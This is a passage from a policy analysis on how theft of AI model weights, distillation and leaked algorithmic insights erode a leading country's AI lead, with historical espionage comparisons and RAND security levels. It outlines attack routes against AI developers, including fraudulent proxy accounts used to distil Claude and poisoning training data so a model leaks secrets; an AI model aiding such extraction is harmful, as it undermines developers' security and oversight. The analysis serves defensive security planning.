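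A rival can keep a stolen model useful for longer by training it further or by using it to train its own models. Both take compute, so the country with fewer chips would still tend to fall behind again.

### When the stolen model speeds up research

A stolen model that can do AI research is useful in itself and could also help the thief develop better models. AI 2027 forecasts that OpenBrain's first research model, Agent-1, would initially make the company's algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster than it would be without AI. It forecasts that later versions of Agent-1 would double the no-AI pace and that Agent-2 would triple it.

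Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of past AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more compute. If a model multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by *m* and compute grows as before, then

overall speed = (*m* + 1) / 2

With Agent-2, *m* is 3, so the leader advances at twice the ordinary speed. Over six months, it makes 12 months' worth of ordinary progress, while a rival with no such model makes six. If the rival steals Agent-2 but has too few chips to get the full benefit, so that its *m* is only 2, it makes nine months' worth. The theft then halves the further gap that would have opened over those six months, in addition to the initial catch-up. The effective lead formula omits this effect because it treats the nominal lead as fixed.

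It is unclear how much a shortage of chips would reduce *m*. In the scenario, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 make algorithmic progress only four times as fast, because extra coding labour has diminishing returns. A thief with half as many copies would therefore lose less than half of the speed-up. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and Anthropic argues that more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. A thief could therefore have plenty of automated researchers but too little compute for their experiments.

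### The theft of Agent-2

The fictional theft in AI 2027 combines most of these effects. In mid-2026, China's leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain. Chinese intelligence expects only one chance to steal the weights, since OpenBrain will probably notice and improve its security. It can steal Agent-1 now, or wait for a better model and risk the security being too strong by then.

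In the AI 2027 scenario, China waits until February 2027 to steal Agent-2. A monitoring system detects the unusual transfer, but too late to stop it. The US president retaliates by ordering cyberattacks on DeepCent. They do little immediate damage because China has moved 40 per cent of its AI compute to a guarded site and cut the site's outside connections.

DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's compute. Its chips are of mixed types and lower average quality, so they are hard to connect, and its training software is slow and prone to failure. DeepCent uses the stolen model, Agent-2, which is good at solving such problems, to improve the system that runs it. Within a month or so, DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the American companies use theirs.

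The theft reduces OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent from about six months to two or three, where it stays through 2027. OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day, so the stolen copy is almost new, and *G* is about one month. DeepCent could therefore gain at most five months. It gains three or four, so *f*, the share of the possible catch-up that the thief achieves, is between 0.6 and 0.8.

AI 2027 has China steal only one model, and describes the decision not to include a second theft as a toss-up. It left out the second partly because OpenBrain and the government could quickly make another theft harder and slower. China would also have less to gain, because it was only two or three months behind. If the outbound data limit made copying the weights take 90 days and DeepCent needed another month to get the model running, it would be four months old, and DeepCent would already have a better one.

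Critics have questioned both reasons. Greenblatt's point about compression, described earlier, weakens the first. If the file took nine days to copy instead of 90, the thief would have the model running after about 1.3 months and could gain up to about another month. That month might be very valuable, since AI research in the scenario keeps getting faster.

Another objection is that China could keep training its own models on the outputs of American ones, even if it could not steal the weights again. In the AI 2027 scenario, this would be harder with a model like Agent-2, which OpenBrain does not release to the public, but China's spies inside the company might help. AI 2027 also assumes that sabotage by the two countries would roughly cancel out, but treats this as very uncertain. If attacking were much easier than defending, both countries could slow down considerably.

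### Reasonable values for *f* and *G*

*G* depends on which model the thief can reach and how quickly it can get the model running. AI 2027 allows about a month to get a stolen model running well. A team with Nvidia chips and the developer's code might need less time, while a team adapting the model to Huawei's chips might need two or three months. *G* is therefore probably one to three months for the leader's newest internal model and three to six months for a released model, which may already be several months old.

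In the nine-month example, a thief that runs the stolen model but learns nothing from it gains an average of two out of a possible seven months over the following year, so *f* is only about 0.3. AI 2027 implies 0.6 to 0.8, but in that scenario China has half of the leader's compute and a model that triples the speed of algorithmic progress. Chinese laboratories have much less compute than that today, so 0.3 to 0.6 seems reasonable for a single theft now. The 0.6 to 0.8 range would be more realistic if China pooled its chips and the stolen model could do much of the research.

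| Theft from a leader nine months ahead | *G* (months) | *f* | Lead after theft (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, today | 3 to 6 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 5.4 to 8.1 |
| Newest internal model, today | 1 to 3 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 4.2 to 7.2 |
| Internal model that speeds up research, with pooled chips | 1 to 3 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 2.6 to 5.4 |

These ranges are judgements based on a scenario and simple arithmetic, since nobody has published a measurement of *f* for a stolen frontier model. The *f* of 0.8 in the original worked example is at the top of the range and applies to a well-resourced thief with a model that speeds up research. With a *G* of two months and an *f* of 0.45, the middle of today's range, a theft would leave a lead of about 5.9 months instead of 3.4. Even today, a thief with continuing access would do much better, with an *f* of about 0.9 in the nine-month example.

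## What stolen technology was worth in earlier rivalries

States have stolen many other technologies, and historians and economists have estimated what some of those thefts were worth.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union followed about four years later, in August 1949, with help from several spies. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who joined Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, in 1944 as part of the British team. According to a Carnegie Corporation of New York summary of work by the historian David Holloway, Fuchs passed on key information about implosion, which uses ordinary explosives to compress nuclear material until it detonates, and a sketch of the bomb showing its components and important dimensions. Oscar Seborer, an engineer at Los Alamos, also gave the Soviets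 information about the design. The Moscow Times reported in *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) that his role had stayed hidden for 70 years.

Holloway believes that the stolen secrets saved the Soviet programme months or even years. The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years. If two years is right, the American lead would have been about six years without the spies, and espionage removed a third of it. If the spies saved only six months, they removed about 11 per cent of the lead.

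American forecasts from the time are weak support for the higher estimate. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes an assessment that gave the Soviet Union five years from 1946, which would have meant a bomb in about 1951, two years later than the actual one in 1949. The forecasters also had to guess at Soviet industry and access to uranium, so the two-year error doesn't measure what the spies contributed. Forecasts also varied widely. Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who had led part of the American project, said in 1948 that the Soviets would need at least four more years and that he wouldn't be surprised if they had no bomb before 1970.

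Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet programme, already had detailed information from Fuchs when Stalin ordered a crash effort in August 1945. According to The New York Review of Books, Kurchatov decided to follow the same route as the Americans and work on both plutonium and uranium-235. Kurchatov knew from the stolen information which methods worked, but the Soviet Union still had to obtain uranium and build the reactors and plants that turned it into bomb material. It got uranium from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, searched for more at home, and used prisoners to mine the deposits it found in Central Asia.

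A thief with model weights could skip most of this work, because the weights are a finished product. The four years the Soviet Union took are therefore a poor guide to how soon a stolen model would be in use. Compute, like uranium, limits how much a thief can do with what it stole. But China already has enough chips to run many copies, whereas the Soviet Union had the design before it had the material for a single bomb.

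In other ways, the atomic secrets were more valuable than weights would be. A bomb design remains useful for many years, while a stolen model may be out of date within months. Soviet scientists also learned how the bomb worked, which could help them design others. A thief would learn much less from a weights file about how to train the next model.

Discovering a theft can also change what the leader does. Fuchs signed a confession in January 1950, and four days later President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) leaves open whether the case affected that order but says it definitely influenced Truman's next directive. An AI developer that had planned to use its lead for safety testing might likewise decide, after a theft, that it no longer had time for it.

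### East Germany's industrial spies

East German industrial espionage is better evidence of what stolen technology was worth than the Soviet atomic programme, because nobody can observe how that programme would have gone without Klaus Fuchs. The East German case involved many thousands of thefts across many industries, which economists can compare with one another.

The Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, recorded what its informants in the West delivered, and its database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. East German companies could request specific technology. In November 1986, the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena requested documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and informants delivered chip technology in 1988. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) used these records to estimate what the spying was worth. It matched about 150,000 items to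 16 industrial sectors using keywords that Stasi evaluators had assigned. Roughly two-thirds of the items concerned computers and electronics.

For each sector, Glitz and Meyersson compared the flow of stolen information with the gap in total factor productivity, a measure of how much a sector produces from a given amount of labour and capital. In simplified form, their 2017 working paper estimates

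change in gap over the next three years = *ρ* × (stolen items ÷ output) + other influences

The other influences include patenting in both countries, the size of the existing gap, lasting differences between sectors, and events that affected every sector in the same year. The estimate of *ρ* is −0.049, with output measured in millions of euros. A typical difference in information flow (one standard deviation) was 1.4 items per million euros. If a sector received that much more information, its gap would shrink by about 0.049 × 1.4, or 6.9 percentage points, relative to other sectors.

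This relationship could be misleading if the Stasi had sent its spies to sectors that were about to catch up anyway. To check, Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only the variation that came from informants already active in 1970, whom the Stasi had recruited before its later priorities took shape. They also looked at what happened when productive informants stopped delivering, for example because they retired or lost their jobs. Both methods gave larger effects than the original one, though the differences were not statistically significant. They also found almost no effect on the gaps between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which did not receive the stolen information.

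In the published version of their paper, Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. Their working paper put East German productivity in 1989 at about 35 per cent of the West German level. On these figures, it would have been about 30 per cent without the two decades of spying.

East Germany's spying was still a bargain. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) estimates the return at roughly 10 billion euros a year. A former head of East German foreign intelligence said its annual operating budget in the late 1980s was only about 13.5 million West German marks and 17.5 million East German marks. His figures may be incomplete, but the return would be enormous even if the true cost was many times higher.

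The productivity gap in electronics, the Stasi's main target, grew despite the spying. West German productivity in the sector was 376 per cent higher than East German productivity in 1972 and 416 per cent higher in 1989. The working paper estimates that the 1989 gap would have been 562 per cent without espionage. West German electronics kept advancing, as AI does, and a constant supply of stolen secrets only slowed the rate at which East Germany fell behind.

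Most of the items had little value. The Stasi began grading them in 1980 and rated only 2.8 per cent of those it graded "very valuable". These had by far the largest estimated effect, though items of low value also appeared to help. The weights of a frontier model would be among the most valuable things a spy could take, so the average stolen document is a poor comparison for them.

### Who can learn from what they steal

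East Germany gained most in the sectors where it was already close to West Germany. In the quarter of cases with the smallest productivity gaps, the estimated effect of each item of information, relative to output, was about six times as large as in the quarter with the second-largest gaps. In the quarter with the largest gaps, the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Glitz and Meyersson suggest that engineers who were close to the frontier could make better use of the new information.

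This complicates the earlier finding that longer leads lose a larger share of their value. That finding assumed that the thief's share of the possible catch-up (*f*) stayed at 0.8 however far behind the thief was. If a thief two years behind could achieve an *f* of only 0.4, the average loss on a 24-month lead in the earlier example would fall from 37 to 18 per cent, well below the loss on a nine-month lead.

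The adjustment should be smaller for weights than for documents, because even a thief far behind the frontier could run the finished model. The East German result applies mainly to later attempts to improve the model or learn from it. China's AI developers are much closer to the frontier than East Germany's electronics industry was, so they would probably learn more.

Stolen technology also seems to have replaced some of East Germany's own research. In the working paper, sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. An increase of one standard deviation in stolen information was associated with a fall of about 0.16 applications per million euros of output, roughly half the East German average. Patents are only a proxy for research, and this result is statistically weaker than the main one. If the result is right, a thief can come to depend on its spies and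 may fall behind quickly once the leader shuts them out.

A Chinese company with a stolen American model might similarly spend less on training its own. But Chinese AI companies compete with one another far more than East German state enterprises did, so those without the stolen model would have strong reason to keep training.

### What the victim loses

Glitz and Meyersson found no significant effect on West German productivity, probably because companies in the two countries sold to largely separate markets. Theft can do more harm when the victim and the thief compete for the same customers. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) examines 164 publicly disclosed cases of espionage against American companies, 80 per cent of which benefited China. Within five years of a successful theft, the victims' revenue and research spending each fell by about 40 per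 cent.

Companies where the attempted theft failed showed no such decline. For example, an employee of the paint maker Valspar copied trade secrets, but police arrested him before he could deliver them. The difference between failed and successful thefts makes it less likely that spies simply chose companies that were already going to decline.

The formula for the effective lead leaves out this kind of damage because it assumes the leader advances at the same speed after a theft. A developer that lost customers to a copy of its own model would have less money for the next one, so the theft could shrink its lead by slowing the developer as well as by helping the thief catch up. The effect would probably be smaller for frontier AI than for the companies in the study. Kao and Tadepalli found the losses concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research, where a stolen technology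 stays valuable for longer. A state that used a stolen model only in secret would also take few customers from the model's developer.

A country that steals technology may gain less than the victim loses. American exports in the targeted sectors fell by 40 per cent over ten years, but Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that China gained market share as a result. They are less certain of the export results than of their results for individual companies, partly because Chinese exports also rose in sectors where the spying had failed.

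### Why stolen designs rarely produce modern weapons

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that stealing designs has become a much less effective way to catch up in weapons. Before the First World War, an industrial country could copy the best warships fairly quickly. In 1905, Japan's navy relied mostly on British-built warships. By 1913, after buying, testing and improving on foreign models, Japan had commissioned two battleships faster and heavier than their British counterparts. Gilli and Gilli count Stalin's Soviet Union among the countries that could still imitate easily, so espionage may achieve less today than it did for the Soviet atomic bomb.

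They attribute the change to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and all of them have to work together. In a modern jet engine, an error of a tenth of a millimetre can matter. Software has grown too, from about 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli give 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines as an example of a relatively low error rate. At that rate, the F-22's code would contain about 10,000 defects.

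A country therefore needs an advanced industry before stolen designs for such a weapon are of much use. It also needs tacit knowledge, the skill that engineers acquire by doing the work and cannot fully write down. Much of this knowledge belongs to whole organisations, so recruiting one spy or stealing one archive won't transfer it. Gilli and Gilli compare Imperial Germany, which quickly matched Britain's Dreadnought battleship despite many obstacles, with China, which struggled to match the F-22 even with the help of global trade and extensive cyber espionage.

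Robert Farley, a scholar of military technology, disputed parts of this account in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). He argued that export controls and intellectual property law probably also hold China back by limiting its access to parts of the industrial base it needs. He added that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, through which countries get advanced technology legally. He also noted that China is ahead of every country except the United States in stealth, the technology that makes aircraft hard to detect.

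Gilli and Gilli answered in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that stealth has spread remarkably slowly, even though the science behind it dates from the 19th century. This is good evidence that stealth is hard to copy, but complexity and export controls would both slow its spread. Which of them matters more is important for AI. If complexity is the main obstacle, China will struggle to make the best chips whatever the US government does, but if export controls matter more, a change of policy could remove the obstacle.

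Horowitz and Pasandideh (2019) also published a response to Gilli and Gilli in *International Security*. Horowitz had earlier warned that closer links with commercial technology could make military technology increasingly "lootable", one of the views Gilli and Gilli set out to rebut.

"Lootable" describes model weights well, whether or not it describes fighter jets. The developer has already done the hard work of making billions of numbers function together, and a thief can copy them exactly without manufacturing any precise parts. A model can also run on many kinds of chip once engineers have adapted the code around it, whereas stolen aircraft software is useful only with the aircraft it was written for.

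Gilli and Gilli's argument applies much better to chips, which take extreme precision and long experience to manufacture. It also applies to training the next model, because much of what a laboratory learns from failed experiments stays with its staff. A thief could run a stolen model on the chips it already had, but to run it more widely and keep up with the leader, it would need its own chip industry or continued access to someone else's.

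## How a lead leaks without theft of weights

If nobody could steal an American company's weights, the theft probability *p* would be zero and the leader would keep its whole nominal lead. But Chinese companies also shorten that lead by learning from American models and methods without taking the weights. The Institute for Progress estimates that compute alone should give the United States a lead of 13 months, twice the measured lead. If that is right, then even with perfect weight security the lead would be 50 per cent shorter than one that didn't leak at all.

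The institute attributes the missing six and a half months to distillation. Some of the difference probably has other causes, including ideas that reach China through publications, former employees and spies. Some may also come from Chinese researchers' own discoveries, which are not leaks, so the true discount from leaks could be well below 50 per cent.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. According to Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Google researchers developed the original form in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and is a former OpenAI board member. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, such as Google's Gemini Flash series.

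Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese company that wants to distil Claude has to get access another way. Proxy services, which the trade calls "transfer stations", resell access through large networks of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one service that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

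The company then sends the teacher many thousands of prompts about the skill it wants, such as coding, and collects the answers. The student trains on these answers much as it would on ordinary text, learning to predict the teacher's words.

The teacher can also help with reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards. DeepSeek also asked Claude to imagine and write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produced examples for a student to imitate. Other prompts can generate tens of thousands of new tasks for the student to practise on.

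Distillation cannot copy a whole model. Toner explains that it lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, but the developer still needs a model to train and the chips and engineers to train it. The new model learns mainly what the prompts cover, and its developer usually sees only the original model's written answers, without the probabilities behind them. The developer also has to wait until the original model is available to customers. A thief with the weights of an unreleased model would face none of these limits.

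However, most defences against weight theft do nothing to stop distillation. Ten billion tokens (the words and parts of words that models read and write) take up roughly 40 gigabytes as plain text, about 2 per cent of the size of the two-terabyte model in the earlier examples. The text leaves the data centre as normal answers to paying customers. A server that recomputes answers to check for hidden data would detect nothing wrong, because the answers are genuine.

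### The alleged campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. It said it had identified each company with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. The same month, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and others of the same practice in a memo to Congress that Mahmood describes in written testimony to the House select committee on China. According to Just Security, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions.

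In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of running a larger distillation campaign against Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that the operators' accounts were linked to Qwen, Alibaba's AI laboratory, and had concentrated on software engineering and agentic reasoning. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to a news report carried by Euronext.

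In September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI added their own accusations. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names six Chinese companies and says the Chinese government was probably aware of their distillation campaigns.

| Alleged by | Companies accused | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
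| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | |
| | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | |
| | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | |
| | All three | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million, from 22 April to 5 June | Almost 25,000 |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI | Millions, containing billions of tokens, since late 2024 | |

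Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, which an ordinary programmer could easily match. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across many accounts, such as thousands of similar prompts about the same narrow skill. The agencies suggest other signs, including accounts that never go idle and new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost immediately.

The companies can also switch to a new teacher model quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

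China rejects the accusations. In April, a White House memo quoted by PC Gamer accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". The Chinese Embassy in Washington called the charges "pure slander", according to Lawfare. The embassy gave no evidence for its denial, and the accusers haven't published enough for outsiders to check their claims.

Distillation is common, as Anthropic acknowledges. A Fortune article (2026) raises the question of where standard industry practice ends and theft begins. The White House distinguishes them by secrecy, scale and purpose. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, has defended "legitimate AI distillation" while condemning covert campaigns to take American technology, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The administration accused Moonshot of using such a campaign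 to copy Anthropic's Fable model. Toner describes the campaigns Anthropic reported in February as breaches of Anthropic's terms of service, and says distillation could perhaps also count as improper acquisition of trade secrets if it recreated a competitor's training data.

### How close distillation can bring a follower

In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Amodei wrote that distillation cannot make Chinese models match or surpass American ones, but can bring them within a few months of the frontier. He argued that distillation takes much less compute than training from scratch, so it partly makes up for China's shortage of chips.

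Amodei competes with the companies he is accusing and wants tighter controls on chips, so his claim needs independent support, but no direct test seems to be public. A good test would compare the same model trained with and without the teacher's answers, or measure whether the Chinese lag grew after American companies blocked the campaigns.

Some indirect evidence supports him. The timing alone makes it hard to catch up fully through distillation. Suppose the leader uses a model internally for two months before releasing it. If a distillation campaign then takes six weeks, as Alibaba's allegedly did, and training and releasing the student takes another six, the student would appear about five months after the leader first had the teacher. By comparison, someone who stole the leader's newest internal weights would probably be one to three months behind.

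Kratsios also said in his April memo that foreign companies could not reproduce the full abilities of American models this way, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The campaigns concentrated on coding and agentic work, where ChinaTalk finds Chinese models closest to American ones. But Chinese companies also put their own research into that area, which may be why they caught up there.

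The bigger disagreement is over how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy. Toner thinks it helps somewhat but is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies can follow so closely. She based this on public information in April, whereas the agencies may have secret intelligence.

Still, the agencies' published argument is weak. They infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much effort the companies made but not how much their models improved. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1, so DeepSeek cannot have used it to train the original R1, though the list may include models used for later versions of V3.

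Their argument about cost is stronger. DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million for training V3 omits the value of any data the company took from American models, as Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports. DeepSeek itself had said the figure excluded its earlier research and experiments.

If distillation accounts for all of the six and a half months, stopping it could eventually double the American lead. If it accounts for a third, stopping it would add about two months. Either gain would take time to appear, because Chinese companies would keep what they had already learned.

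Companies are unlikely to stop distillation completely. The agencies recommend stricter identity checks, sharing information between companies, and subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive. A company can also send suspects to a weaker model without telling them. But Toner warns that such measures will sometimes catch legitimate customers, and that concentrating on distillation could divert resources from countering more serious threats. Lawfare expects Chinese laboratories to find ways around the countermeasures and considers limits on chip exports more effective.

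### Algorithmic insights

Rivals can also take the leader's algorithmic insights, which are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as an improved training recipe or a way to run a model with fewer chips. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) cites research showing that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the same chips could do about three times as much each year.

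Over the same sort of period, developers increased the compute they used to train frontier models about fivefold a year. Together, better methods and more compute multiply effective compute by about 15 each year. On a logarithmic scale, where equal multiples count equally, the share of progress that comes from better methods is

log 3 / log 15 ≈ 41%

A rival nine months behind could therefore gain up to 3.7 months by obtaining everything the leader had learned about methods in those nine months. That is slightly more than the roughly three months it would gain from a single theft of weights under today's conditions, using the middle of the earlier range for *f*. In practice the gain from methods would be smaller, because the rival would already have discovered or heard of many of them, and some would work only with more chips than it has.

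Stolen insights can also stay useful for longer than stolen weights, because a stolen model soon falls behind, while a training method can improve several generations of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers teach a model to respond better. Someone who had stolen that idea before its publication would not have gained a new model, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards, provided they had the necessary compute, data and engineers.

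### Why insights are harder to protect than weights

A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages, presentations and employees' heads, because researchers need them to do their work. Some insights are also visible from outside the company. When OpenAI released a model that reasoned at length before answering, competitors learned that the approach worked, even without knowing the details.

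Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. For example, the transformer design underlies most current language models, but its central idea is simple enough to leak in a conversation at a party.

In his forecast for AI 2027, Dean counts a theft of secrets as successful if the thief gets one kilobyte, about 170 words, of the ten most important kilobytes from the past month. Stealing weights means moving about two terabytes. Dean describes this as about a million times as much data, but it is two billion times as much. Even under the outbound data limit in AI 2027, 1.3 megabytes a second, a kilobyte would get out in less than a thousandth of a second.

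Dean thinks even a fairly amateur attempt could succeed, for example by bribing an office cleaner with $5,000. He estimates that a leading American company would have about 2,000 employees with broad access to its important secrets in 2026. Even if the company cut that number to 200, he thinks at least one of them would probably still be a spy or a coerced employee.

RAND's 2026 report lists 44 attack vectors in nine categories. Most come from the institute's earlier list of 38 for weights. The six new ones are:

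- drawing information out of employees in conversation
- learning secrets from former employees
- watching or listening from outside a building
- watching or listening from inside it
- reading a screen over somebody's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives secrets away.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on a literature review and on 20 experts, who rated how feasible each method was for attackers with different resources. The experts considered several methods feasible even for amateurs, including the use of exposed passwords and badly configured systems. RAND's earlier experts judged that no method would give amateurs a 60 per cent chance of stealing weights. The two groups used different scales, so the comparison is only rough. Brass-Gershovich's experts were most concerned about human intelligence, which includes employees who reveal secrets by accident.

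The company's own AI tools are another risk. A coding assistant that can read all of the company's code might show an employee secrets from a project the employee isn't allowed to see.

### Security levels for insights

RAND now has five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights. Each includes the measures from the corresponding level for weights, partly because weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. The main additional defence is compartmentalisation, dividing secrets among groups so that few people know all of them.

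| Level | Examples of added measures | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private test versions of AI models; software that detects intrusions | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments; monitoring for insiders; no personal devices for AI research | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments; two people present for access to the most sensitive secrets; strict rules on foreign travel | Likely to change how the company works |
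| ISL5 | No remote work on secrets; nobody in more than one top compartment; living quarters on site | Severe |

A company can protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4, against standard state operations, but its insights only at ISL2. That would be reasonable if the company expected thieves to target its weights, but a state could still learn many of its methods.

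### Hiring, publication and open weights

Researchers who change jobs take what they know with them, even if their employer can stop them from taking documents. Toner says algorithmic secrets often move between companies and countries in this way. Hiring a few people from a leading company could therefore be cheaper than spying on it, and much of what they bring may be legal to use. Outsiders have stolen such secrets too, as in 2023, when an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology.

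Competitors also learn from published research. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, which made it available to every competitor. Companies now share less, but published research still helps followers choose what to try. The leader can also learn from its rivals' papers, such as DeepSeek's detailed account of how it trained R1, which came out a few months after OpenAI had demonstrated a similar approach.

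A company that releases a model with open weights gives everyone the file that a thief would otherwise have to steal. Amodei points out that nobody can withdraw the weights once they are public. Releasing a model that is well behind the frontier reduces the country's lead only a little, but the model can still be useful to rivals. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b as one of its teacher models.

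### Whether these leaks make weight security pointless

A company might reasonably question spending heavily to protect its weights when its lead can leak in so many other ways. A rival state could try for years to steal them and would need to succeed only once. Even if the company stopped the theft, the rival could still distil the released version and hire the people who built it. The security measures would also slow the company's research and might drive researchers to its competitors.

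Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, agrees in his early 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that protecting most algorithmic secrets would probably cost too much. But he thinks companies can protect the weights of their most capable models, because the files are very large and almost nobody needs direct access to them. Customers and most researchers only need to send a model questions and receive its answers.

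He compares weights with the private keys that secure internet traffic. Billions of people depend on the most important of these keys, and criminals could make a fortune by stealing them. The organisations that hold them still routinely keep them safe, because other people can use the keys' results without handling the keys. Weights are much harder to protect in one respect, because a frontier model runs on thousands of chips, while a private key can stay inside a single small device.

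Brundage also argues that weights matter most in the end. Algorithmic secrets are valuable because they help a company make better weights or use them more effectively, and most AI chips run existing models instead of training new ones. He notes that even if DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's o1 to make R1, R1 performed worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests.

The case for weight security is strongest for models that a company hasn't released. Rivals can't distil a model they have no access to, so stealing its weights is the only way to get a working copy. Weight security also keeps the model from criminals and small states, which could run a stolen model but lack the skill or compute to train a comparable one by distillation or with stolen methods.

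The case is weaker for a lead that has to last for years. A rival with enough chips and good access to the leader's methods could keep improving its own models without stealing one. Brundage's argument also relied on the size of the weights, but later research suggested that thieves could compress them much further than companies normally do.

The earlier formula can roughly estimate how much weight security is still worth. The table sets *f* to 0.45, the middle of today's range, and assumes that a stolen model leaves the thief two months behind. It compares the present lead with the 13-month lead that compute alone might give the United States.

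| | Lead without theft | Lead after theft | Months lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With today's leaks | 6.5 months | 4.5 months | 2.0 | 31% |
| With no leaks | 13 months | 8.1 months | 4.9 | 38% |

Leaks do reduce the value of weight security, as the sceptics argue. A theft today would shorten the lead by about two months, compared with about five if nothing else leaked. Those two months are still almost a third of the lead that remains after the leaks. The leader would also lose them suddenly, perhaps in the middle of a plan that depended on them, whereas the measured lead already reflects steady leaks. If American companies managed to stop distillation and keep their methods secret, they would have even more reason to protect their weights.

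## What security costs in speed

The measures that protect an AI developer's weights also tend to delay its next model. The delay shortens the developer's nominal lead, which can offset some of the months that security was meant to save.

### How protection slows research

AI research is mostly a cycle of having an idea, changing code, running an experiment and reading the results. Suppose a cycle takes four working days and a security review adds a fifth. The researcher then completes 20 per cent fewer experiments, or about 6 per cent fewer if only a quarter of them need a review. The proposed SL5 standard would cause delays of this kind, because it would allow only tested and signed code to run next to the weights.

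Limiting access to the weights creates queues. A researcher who used to examine a model's inner workings directly has to ask one of the few colleagues who still can. If a company also divides its staff into teams that can't see one another's work, two teams may spend weeks on the same bad idea, and an engineer who would have spotted a mistake in another team's code never reads it. On a network with no internet connection, staff have to bring in every software tool and update through a security check.

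Vetting delays new employees. If a fifth of a company's technical staff are new each year and each of them waits three months for clearance, the company loses up to 5 per cent of its technical staff's time. The loss would be smaller if they could work on less sensitive projects while they waited.

Adding up these percentages would probably exaggerate the slowdown. Experiments also wait for chips, so a day of review may cause no delay if the chips were busy anyway. Secrecy could also slow research less once a company has automated much of the work, because fewer people would need to know its methods. Dean expects this to help the leading American company cut the number of employees with broad access to its latest secrets from about 2,000 in 2026 to about 100 by the end of 2027.

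### Money costs

Guards, shielded rooms and security engineers are expensive, but frontier AI companies can find money more easily than time. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, according to the Associated Press.

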